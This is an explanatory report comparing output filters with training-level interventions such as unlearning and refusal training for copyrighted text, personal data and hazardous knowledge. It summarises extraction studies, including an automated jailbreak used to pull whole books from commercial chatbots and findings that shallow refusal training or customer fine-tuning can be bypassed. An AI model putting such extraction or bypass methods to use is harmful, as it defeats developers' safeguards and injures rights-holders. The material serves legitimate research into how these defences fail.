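# Output filters versus changing the model: copyright, personal data and hazardous knowledge

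## What a filter changes and what training changes

Generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, sometimes produce material that their developers want to keep from users. A chatbot may reproduce pages of a copyrighted novel, give out a private person's telephone number, or help with a step in making a biological weapon. Developers can leave the model unchanged and add an output filter, software that checks the model's text and blocks or alters it before the user sees it. Or they can make a training-level intervention, which is any change to the training data, the training procedure or the model itself. Commercial products often combine the two approaches, which differ in what remains in the model and who can undo them.

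### The path of one answer

When someone asks a chatbot how a dangerous virus enters a cell, the answer depends on choices the developer made months earlier, starting with which text to collect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models as sources. The cleaning methods it lists include deduplication and automatic classification. Data filtering happens at this stage, when the developer removes unwanted documents or passages before training begins.

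Training turns the text into weights, the large collection of numbers that make up the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the weights determine a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. After "The dog barked at the", a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon". To produce an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again. The weights contain no separate entry for any document, and even the people who build models typically cannot say where in the weights a particular piece of information is stored, so it cannot be deleted the way a row can be deleted from a database.

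A model at this stage continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning gives it that behaviour by changing its weights through further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline certain requests, so it also changes the weights.

The developer then builds the model into a product, where other software may screen the user's prompt, add hidden instructions, and screen the answer. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show how much can depend on this software, because Anthropic describes them as "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, here allowed and disallowed) that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic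 judges that the model could give meaningful help to a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon. That ability is in the weights of both products.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama series, run the model without output filters and retrain it.

### Memorisation and extraction

Much of what a model learns is general, such as grammar or facts that thousands of documents repeat, but some of it is specific to one document. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorisation happens during training, whether or not anybody later prompts for the text. Extraction means getting the memorised text out. When it works,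 it shows that the weights encode the text, because the text could not be anywhere else (Cooper and Grimmelmann, quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025).

A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one. Lemley and Cooper report that a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter book was enough to make Llama 3.1 70B generate nearly the whole book. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced only plausible invented text. The model may never have memorised that novel, or a different method might have extracted it. Likewise, when someone tests whether a model has lost a text, failing to recover it leaves the question open, although recovering it would settle the matter.

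### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that researchers now call "unlearning". Removal means ensuring that particular data or knowledge did not shape, or no longer shapes, the model's weights. Suppression means making an output less likely or hiding it, though the knowledge behind it may remain.

The usual standard for removal is retraining from scratch. The developer takes the unwanted documents out of the dataset and trains a new model, which those documents cannot have affected. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that match this standard, and they state it formally. Let D be the full training set and F the part to forget. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so a training procedure yields a probability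 distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the altered model has the same distribution as a model trained on D without F. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. A common version, inspired by the mathematics of privacy, requires that for every set S of possible models

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

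and that the same inequality hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell from the model which of the two procedures produced it.

Developers of large language models rarely come close to this. Retraining costs too much to repeat for each request, and the cheaper methods that carry guarantees mostly come from simpler kinds of machine learning or require the developer to have planned for deletion before the original training run. Bogen and colleagues observe that most unlearning methods for generative models therefore aim for suppression.

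Like a filter, training can suppress information without removing it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, classifies fine-tuning on replies such as "I don't know" as suppression, although it can update every weight in the model. The survey also discusses findings that many methods meant to remove information may in practice only suppress it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern in image classifiers. After most of the 12 unlearning methods tested, the supposedly forgotten information could still be recovered from the network's intermediate layers.

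| Intervention | When it acts | Changes the weights? | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Yes, through what the model learns from | Removal of the chosen text |
| Training that memorises less | During training | Yes | Less text encoded word for word |
| Refusal training | After the main training run | Yes | Suppression |
| Unlearning | After the main training run | Yes | Removal in intention, often suppression in fact |
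| Output filter | After the model has produced text | No | Suppression |

Refusal training may affect only a small part of an answer, which would partly explain how it works. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training in the models of that time mainly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens. An answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. If something makes the answer open differently, the model may continue much as it would have before safety training. In one experiment, making a refusal opening more likely in a model without safety training raised its measured safety to about that of a model with it. Later work cited in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) similarly found that post-training changed the internal signal for refusal but kept the model's representations of knowledge.

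This evidence comes from particular models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns against concluding that safety training as a whole amounts to a filter added to the model. Unlike a filter, refusal training is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy includes it, though retraining the copy may remove it.

### When the data are gone and the output is not

Bogen and colleagues consider a developer who deletes every training document that contains a particular telephone number and retrains the model from scratch. The new model could still produce that number, because it has learned from other telephone numbers how long they are and how their digits are grouped. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of memorisation, describes a related mechanism in repeating and incrementing sequences. The model learns a template and fills it in, so it can produce a sequence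 perfectly "even if it never appeared during training".

The telephone number is a thought experiment, and a string of digits with no name attached does little harm. A second example from Bogen and colleagues is more troubling. A developer removes one person's records and retrains the model, but the remaining data describe many similar people. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details and asks about their health, and the model infers a condition from the other people's data. Deleting more of the person's records would not help, because none are left. Bogen and colleagues call such information latent, meaning that the model can derive it even though it never appears literally in the training data. Retraining without certain documents directly removes only what they call observed information, which is the information those documents contain.

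Their other main example is a real system, CommonCanvas, a family of image generators whose developers wanted to avoid unlicensed pictures. They used roughly 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, and wrote the captions with another model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which includes the developers' account, reports that people rated the largest version about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, a generator trained on a far larger web collection. The training set held no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, so for that one target CommonCanvas can stand in for a model retrained after careful deletion. It still drew a recognisable Mickey Mouse when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". The likely source is personal photographs, for example from Disney World, that happened to show the character and that their owners had released under open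 licences. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) point to generative models that reproduce copyrighted content without explicit training on it, and conclude that a model that matches a retrained one can still produce unwanted outputs.

CommonCanvas learned what Mickey Mouse looks like from photographs in its training data, so the result doesn't show that a model can produce a character it has never seen. The developers selected images by licence, which was a poor way to exclude characters because a photograph's licence doesn't indicate which characters appear in it. A stricter developer could find and remove the holiday photographs too, but would then have to decide about fancy-dress costumes, parodies and other cartoon mice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a really thorough deletion of Spider-Man might take in comic books,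 spiders and the colours red and blue. Long before that point, the developer would be deleting material that nobody objects to.

### When the output is gone and the data are not

An output filter fails in the opposite direction, because it hides objectionable text from the user but leaves the weights unchanged. Lemley and Cooper note that a deployed product may withhold text that its model has memorised. To the user, this looks the same as a model that never learned the text. The difference matters when someone finds wording that the filter misses, when the weights leak or the developer publishes them, or when a law applies to the training itself. For example, if someone complains that a company trained on their data without consent, preventing the chatbot from repeating the data does little to address the complaint.

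Filters also need information about whatever they block. A filter that stops pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, and was probably trained on pictures of him. To block a telephone number, the operator may have to keep it on file. Bogen and colleagues conclude that even if a developer could remove a piece of information from a model, the wider system might still have to hold it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Alkhatib and colleagues think that removal is the wrong goal for most purposes. They argue that a person should prefer a model that trained on their data but is certified not to reveal private facts about them over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts. Part of their argument is that two models can have nearly the same weights and behave quite differently. In the toy model f(x) = a·b·x, for example, a small change δ in b changes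 the output by a·δ·x, which can be arbitrarily large if a is large. A user therefore learns little about what a model will output from a proof that its weights are close to those of a retrained model. Alkhatib and colleagues would rather have a statistical limit on how often unwanted output occurs.

This position is reasonable for a product that stays under its owner's control. But the guarantee they use as their leading example holds only if new inputs are statistically interchangeable with the data the developer calibrated it on, and someone trying to get past a safeguard picks inputs because they are unusual. A limit on the deployed product's outputs also does not apply to a copy of the model that somebody else has retrained.

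### Four tests and who can apply them

A fair comparison between filters and training-level interventions has to put the same questions to both.

The first test is whether the unwanted material appears in ordinary use, when people are not looking for it. Either a filter or training can pass this test.

In deliberate evasion, a user with access only to the chat window or the programming interface looks for a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets past the safeguards. Output filters and refusal training are both vulnerable to jailbreaks. A model that lacks the knowledge can reveal less, although a determined user can sometimes paste the missing information into the prompt and have the model reason from it, a problem Bogen and colleagues also raise.

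The third test is modification of the weights, which two groups can attempt. The first is customers of companies that let them fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. These customers never possess the weights, and the company can keep its filters running around the altered model, but the extra training may weaken the model's refusals. The second group is people who hold the weights, either because they downloaded an open-weight model or because they stole a copy of a closed one. An output filter offers no protection against them because they can leave it out. They can also retrain the model as often as they like and interfere with its internal calculations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release. For training-level interventions, the useful measure is how much further training it takes to bring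 back the knowledge that the developer removed or suppressed.

Finally, both filters and training can wrongly block or degrade answers for legitimate users. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests because the company has chosen a wide safety margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company had earlier rewritten the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it to trigger on far fewer benign questions. This did not change the main model. Mistakes in the weights can be harder to trace, because Bogen and colleagues warn that removing or suppressing one set of facts may change answers about seemingly unrelated ones. Tests limited to the blocked topic would miss these changes.

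### Texts, people and bodies of knowledge

The results also depend on what the developer wants to block. A song or a file of source code has fixed wording, so a filter can compare the model's output with it directly. Tracing the song to its sources in the training data is harder. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song or book may not know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates support that behaviour. Facts about a person can be worded in any way, and a model may infer them from data about other people. Hazardous knowledge is even more diffuse. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a high-school chemistry course, which contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that knew no chemistry. The standard of success also varies. *Machine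 Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) separates requests to withdraw private or copyrighted data, where the owner may demand proof that the data are gone, from attempts to correct a model's dangerous or outdated knowledge, where people often accept a model that is safe enough.

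## Filters that block matches to existing code and text

Copilot, an AI assistant from the code-sharing site GitHub, suggests code as a programmer types. Some suggestions reproduce code that other people have published under licences with conditions, such as crediting the author. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added an optional filter in June 2022 that blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters matching public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks.

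### Copilot's filter

Copilot now compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. The index excludes private repositories and code from other sites, so the filter doesn't protect code that a programmer publishes only elsewhere. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so a search may miss recent code or return code that its owner has since deleted.

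If the user has chosen "Block", Copilot withholds any suggestion that matches or nearly matches existing code. If the user has chosen "Allow", Copilot can show the suggestion with links to the matching code and the name of its licence, if GitHub found one. Individual subscribers can change this setting themselves, while people who get Copilot through an organisation inherit the organisation's choice. Businesses have a reason to leave the filter on, because GitHub promises to protect business customers from legal claims if they use it. The promise also covers customers who allow matches, provided they comply with the licences that Copilot cites.

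The "Allow" option exists because a match isn't always a problem. Many licences permit copying with credit, and some code is so ordinary that no one would mind it being copied. GitHub tells users to test matching by asking for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that thousands of people have solved in nearly the same way. Block mode would withhold that harmless answer, but this should be rare, since GitHub finds matches in fewer than 1% of suggestions.

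Block mode has a bigger gap in Copilot's agents, which write and change code with less supervision. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that the background coding agent does not support Block mode. Even if the customer has chosen Block, the agent delivers the matching code and adds a link to the original in its log. GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot's command-line tool and Spark, a tool for building apps, may also produce matches despite the setting, and that Spark gives no reference to the source. A company that relies on Block therefore loses some of its protection as its programmers move from suggestions to agents.

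### How a matching filter works

GitHub has not published its exact method. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built their own filter, MemFree decoding, to study the general approach in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022).

A filter of this kind cuts the protected text into overlapping sequences of n tokens, known as n-grams, and stores them in an index. If n is 4 and each word is one token, "the dog barked at the moon" yields "the dog barked at", "dog barked at the" and "barked at the moon". While the model writes, the filter joins each proposed token to the n − 1 tokens before it and looks up the result in the index. If the model has written "barked at the" and proposes "moon", the filter finds a match and intervenes.

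The program could discard the whole answer and run the model again, but a model that has memorised a passage well may keep producing it. MemFree instead sets the probability of "moon" to zero and lets the program choose among the remaining tokens, perhaps giving "barked at the cat". This leaves the weights unchanged but requires control over the step that picks each token. A company that only receives finished text from somebody else's model doesn't have that control.

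Storing every n-gram from a large training set as text would take a great deal of memory, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. The filter starts as a long row of bits, all 0. To add an n-gram, the software applies k hash functions, each of which converts the n-gram into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it calculates the same k positions and reads the bits there. Adding an n-gram sets all of its bits to 1, so the filter never misses one that was added, and a 0 at any position proves that the n-gram is not in the set. If all the bits are 1, the n-gram is probably in the set, but other n-grams may have set those bits, so the filter can report a false match.

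The operator can choose how often false matches occur. For N different n-grams and a false-match rate f, the row needs about

m = N × ln(1/f) / (ln 2)²

bits, and the best number of hash functions is about (m/N) × ln 2. At a rate of 1%, this works out at 9.6 bits for each n-gram and seven hash functions. Ippolito and colleagues needed only 1.6 gigabytes for the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes, because they stored only ten-token sequences that occurred at least ten times. Storing all of them would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

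A 200-token answer contains 191 ten-token sequences. At an error rate of 1% per sequence, about 85% of such answers would trigger at least one false match if the errors are independent. This is tolerable in MemFree because each error replaces only one token. A filter that discarded the whole answer would need a far lower rate, and by the formula above, a rate of one in a million takes three times as much memory as one in a hundred.

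### What exact matching misses

Suppose someone copies a 1,000-word article and replaces every twentieth word. The copy is still 95% identical to the original, and any reader would recognise it. But its longest unbroken run of original text is 19 words, so a filter that looks for 20-word matches finds none.

A ten-word filter would catch this copy but miss one that changed every tenth word, which would still be 90% identical. Replacing every nth word avoids any n-word match while leaving (n − 1)/n of the text intact. With a smaller n, a copy must change more words to get past the filter, but the filter also blocks more common phrases. Even at ten tokens, MemFree blocked the names of some American laws. The problem was worse in languages other than English, because the model that Ippolito and colleagues used split words in those languages into more tokens, so ten tokens covered fewer words.

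MemFree can also cause near-copies of this kind. When it forbids the tenth token of a memorised passage, the model may substitute something trivial and then return to the original. Ippolito and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models trained on the Pile. They took 30,000 passages from the training data, gave the models the first 50 tokens of each, and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the passages exactly without a filter, but only four with MemFree. Those four occurred too rarely in the training data for the researchers to include them in the index.

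The filter worked almost exactly as designed, but some of the remaining outputs differed from the original only in spelling, punctuation or the use of "&" for "and". Exact matching also undercounts memorisation when no filter is running. The researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they instead counted any continuation that scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping wording. They cautioned that this threshold is rough and could include text that a person wouldn't consider a copy.

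They also tested the 2022 version of Copilot with its filter on. The filter blocked a famous function from the video game *Quake* when they asked for it in the ordinary way, but superficial changes to the style of the request produced the function in a slightly altered form. Some unaltered prompts also led to near-copies, in which the model made small mistakes that kept the text from matching. These results do not show how the current filter performs. However, GitHub was already promising at the time that the filter would catch near matches, so the same promise in today's documentation is weak evidence of an improvement.

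### Filters compared with instructions and unlearning

A developer who wants to stop a model from copying a newspaper's articles could also tell it not to, or try to make it unlearn them. Wei, Shi and colleagues compared these options on the same texts in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024), using a benchmark named CoTaEval. They wanted a method that would stop the copying without making the model forget the facts in the articles, because American copyright law does not protect facts.

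For the main comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on news articles until it had memorised many of them. They put 1,000 articles on a blocklist, gave the model the opening of each, and compared its continuation with the real one using eight measures of exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning. The researchers combined these into a win rate, which is the chance that, on a random article and measure, a method's output is less similar to the original than that of another randomly chosen method. The win rate ranks the methods but does not measure the share of copying that each one stopped.

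| Method | Win rate against copying | Score on facts in blocked articles | General knowledge score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.6% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 1.00× |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.00× |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 0.94× |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 0.53× |
| Unlearning (range of four methods) | 30.3–66.2% | 16.9–28.3 | 15.8–33.1 | 1.00× |

The system prompt is a set of written instructions given to the model before the user's message, here telling it not to reproduce copyrighted material. R-CAD looks up the protected article, calculates how seeing it would change the model's next-token probabilities, and shifts them in the opposite direction. This requires running the model twice, which is why generation is slower. R-CAD's score for facts is misleadingly high because the method was inactive during those questions. When the researchers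 made it retrieve the relevant article every time, the score fell to 5.7.

Unlearning produced the highest win rates but also did the most damage. The most successful variant, which trained the model to answer "I don't know" about the blocked articles, lost about 30% of the score for facts. Two others lost more than half of that score and about half of the model's general knowledge. Finding good settings for each method took roughly 30 hours on a specialised chip, and a developer might have to repeat that work for each new request. Wei and colleagues did not test some newer unlearning methods, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best current methods work.

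MemFree scored 24.8%, only slightly better than the 19.6% for no intervention. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the near-copies that Ippolito and colleagues had found, since a misspelling or an extra space gets text past the filter without making it much less similar to the original. MemFree did better in a second experiment, where the prompt included the article, as it might when a chatbot searches the web. With the 7B model, it scored 45.7%, against 25.4% for no intervention. The system prompt scored 59.1% with that model but only 28.4% with the larger Llama 2 70B, where MemFree scored 62.8%. Whether instructions work better than filtering evidently depends on the model.

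In the second experiment, a shorter match length prevented more copying but also lowered the model's score for facts in the blocked articles. With n at 24, MemFree had no measurable effect on the score, which stayed at 53.9, but with n at 6 the score fell to 47.3.

### Rewriting the copied passages

An average can hide the occasional output that reproduces half an article. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore adapted CoTaEval to measure the longest passage that each method let through. They fine-tuned a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the articles they wanted to protect, including 28,000 from the *New York Times*.

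System prompts did not shorten the longest stretch of copied text. For *Times* articles, it was 542 characters with or without the prompt. For a second collection, from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it was 575 characters with the prompt and 314 without. MemFree cut the longest stretch to 73 characters for the *Times* and 164 for the second collection, though its substitutions sometimes left words with missing endings.

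Zhang and colleagues propose a different use of the Bloom filter, which they call BloomScrub. After the answer is complete, BloomScrub finds passages that match the index and has a language model rewrite them. It checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. The rewriting model can rephrase the whole text, so the result differs from the original by more than a few scattered words. The longest copied stretches fell to 54 and 50 characters, and the model's score for facts barely changed.

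If rewriting fails, the system can refuse to answer, which guarantees that no user will see a quotation from the indexed texts longer than a chosen limit. Without refusals, 10.9% of answers based on the *Times* articles still contained a match longer than 50 characters, and refusals reduced this to zero. Some of these matches would have been harmless, because a long name such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" (62 characters) can exceed the limit by itself and is hard to reword. The guarantee covers only exact wording, so a close paraphrase or a translation would pass. Zhang and colleagues describe non-literal copying as an open problem.

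### Keeping an index

The best argument for matching filters is that an operator can change them easily. At the lookup speed Ippolito and colleagues measured, adding a novel of 100,000 tokens to a Bloom filter would take about half a second. Removing a book after its publisher grants a licence is harder, because other works may share its bits in the filter, but the operator can rebuild the filter without retraining the model. A filter can also serve many models. GitHub searches billions of files within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and offers the same service through Microsoft's Azure cloud to developers who use other models.

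Filters can also keep working after a model's weights change. Wei, Zhang and their colleagues deliberately trained their models to memorise articles, and the filters still worked on the output. Filters would also work on a hosted model that customers fine-tune, provided the index contained the material they trained it on, but not on a downloaded model.

The index is also the main practical burden. A filter can block only works that are in the index, so somebody has to know which works need protection and obtain a copy of each. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that licenses posts from the discussion site Reddit. Some of those posts may contain pirated text, and the company cannot realistically trace where every passage came from.

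He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, avoid the index by using a second model. This "safe" model has trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it should have had little opportunity to memorise protected books. For each token, the method combines its probabilities with those of the more capable main model:

p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^w × p_main(token)^(1 − w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Where the two models agree, w can stay near 0, which leaves the main model's output almost unchanged. When they disagree sharply, the main model may be reproducing memorised text, so the method raises w just enough to keep the combined distribution within a set distance of the safe model's. Each answer has a total budget for this distance, which starts smaller if the prompt looks like memorised text.

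He and colleagues tested the method on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. It removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the main model and the safe one. Adding a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 70B made generation take only about 1.1 times as long. But the guarantee is looser than BloomScrub's because the budget limits an average over all the answers the model might give, so it can still allow a small chance of a long copied passage.

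## Books recovered from deployed chatbots

A matching filter is needed only if the model behind it has memorised copyrighted text. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much of a given book a model can reproduce. They examined open-weight models with no safeguards, commercial models with their safeguards on, and models the researchers had fine-tuned.

### Memorised books in open-weight models

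*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covered 13 models when it first appeared in 2025 and covers 14 in its current version. The researchers tested the models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers used as training data. They picked 100 at random. The other 100 included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

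A single attempt to make a model continue a passage can fail where the next would succeed, because the choice of each token is partly random. The researchers therefore used probabilistic extraction, which calculates the chance of success. They took 50 tokens from the book as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. If the target consists of the tokens x₁ to x₅₀, the chance that the model produces it exactly is

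p = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(x₅₀ | prompt, x₁, …, x₄₉)

Anyone who holds the weights can read these 50 probabilities from a single run of the model, without generating any text.

A product of so many numbers below 1 is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would produce the whole target only 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a target as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which takes an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. Then they worked out how much of the book lay inside at least one extracted target.

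For Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book, the share was about 96%. Even at a threshold of 50%, where the model would produce the target in at least half of all attempts, it was 43%. According to Understanding AI's *Meta’s Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* (2025), Mark Lemley, one of the researchers, had expected 1 or 2% and was most surprised by the variation between books.

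The amount memorised varies widely between books and between models. At a threshold of 1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91% of the Harry Potter book but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*. At the same threshold, an earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised 25% of the Harry Potter book, and Pythia 12B, a smaller model that also trained on Books3, had memorised 0.4%. At the usual 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two Chinese models of about the same size, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek V1 67B, had memorised 6% and 4%.

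Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole of Books3. A company could accurately cite that average in court even if its model contained nearly all of *1984*. The amount that can be extracted also depends on the length of the prompt. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

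To check that the method was detecting memorisation and not good guessing, the researchers ran it on text the models could not have memorised. One check used books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold. In one of these novels, even the most predictable passage had only about a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated. Another check used Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it reproduced only famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible, which it could have learned elsewhere.

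### Four commercial models

The open-weight models in that study continued whatever text they received, whereas commercial models come with safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States. They ran the tests through the companies' programming interfaces in August and September 2025. Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised most of the 13 books, so the selection favoured high recovery.

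The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. They used an automated jailbreak on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without one.

They measured the results by near-verbatim recall, which is the share of a book's words that appear in long, nearly exact passages of the output, in the right order. A program first finds the runs of words that the output and the book have in common. It joins neighbouring runs that are no more than two words apart and discards anything still shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. Only the matching words in the passages that remain are counted. For example, if a model reproduces 60 words, gets one wrong and reproduces the next 50, the measure counts 110 words, but it does not count an isolated run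 of 90 correct words.

The measure is strict because the companies do not publish their training data. Researchers usually accept an exact match of about 38 words as evidence of memorisation, since a shorter one could be a stock phrase or a chance match. Ahmed and colleagues set the minimum at 100 words so that they could infer that a passage had been in the training data without seeing the data. But such a strict measure misses some real copying, such as passages that a model reproduces out of order.

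The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Jailbreak attempts | Longest passage | Cost after the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 258 | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | None | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | None | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 5,179 | 821 words | $1.37 |

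Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the models on these results. They tuned the settings for each model separately to get as much text as possible and mostly report the best run, so a different method might have produced a different order.

The Harry Potter results were also unusual, because most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book being tested. The main exceptions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced more than 94% of four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. None of the four models began reproducing *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, or a novel published at the end of July 2025, which the researchers had included as a check because it was too recent to be in the training data.

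A low percentage can still mean a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4% came to about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of *The Great Gatsby* contained 97.5% of the novel but also repeated long stretches of it, so a high percentage does not guarantee a readable copy.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app. The method still worked on some of the systems on 9 December. No comparable test of the companies' later models seems to have been published, so these figures from 2025 models are only weak evidence about their successors.

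### Fine-tuning on plot summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (ICML 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether customers who fine-tune a hosted model could extract books it had memorised during its original training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand detailed plot summaries into prose in an author's style, as a commercial writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books, by 47 authors, that they had left out of the fine-tuning data.

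Their main measure, book memorisation coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five words reproduced in any output. If a novel contains the sentence "The rain had stopped before they reached the house" and an output includes "had stopped before they reached", those five words count as covered. The researchers generated 100 outputs for each passage of 300 to 500 words, compared every output with the whole book and pooled the matches. They removed phrases of five or more words that also appeared in the summary, since the model could have copied them from there.

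Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. When the researchers fine-tuned the three models on an author's other books, average coverage of the books left out of fine-tuning rose to 35%, and the highest was about 61%. They then fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Average coverage was 49%, and for some books it reached 85 to 90%. The longest passage reproduced exactly exceeded 460 words.

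Training on Murakami gave higher scores for other authors' books than training on those authors themselves, probably because the two experiments used different test books. The Murakami experiment included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Da Vinci Code*, and coverage correlated strongly with a book's popularity.

Several comparisons suggest that the fine-tuning exposed text the models had already memorised rather than teaching them the books. Five other randomly chosen pairings of training author and test author gave results close to those from Murakami, as did fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain. Fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning examples reactivate memorised text only if they resemble text from the model's original training. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the comparison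 between Woolf and the generated stories used only one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, and Woolf's prose differs from simple generated stories in many ways besides its presence in the training data.

The researchers also found that the three models had high coverage of the same books and often of the same words. The correlation between any two models' scores was at least 0.90. The researchers attribute this to shared training data, which is plausible, especially since 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. But easily predicted phrases would also tend to be the same for all three models.

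### The dispute over five-word matches

A. Feder Cooper, who worked on both earlier studies, has sharply criticised the coverage figures. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) accepts that the passages of hundreds of words are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text. Researchers had already obtained pieces of *New York Times* articles by fine-tuning ChatGPT. But Cooper objects to counting matches of only five words, when the usual minimum is about 37. Matches that short can occur by chance, particularly when the researchers generate about 100 times as much text as the book contains. A single match also counts as covering every place in the book where the phrase occurs. And because the summaries follow the original passage closely, they may lead the model to the author's wording even after the researchers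 remove shared phrases.

Liu and colleagues published the figures needed to see how much this matters. They sorted the covered words by the length of the longest match that contained them:

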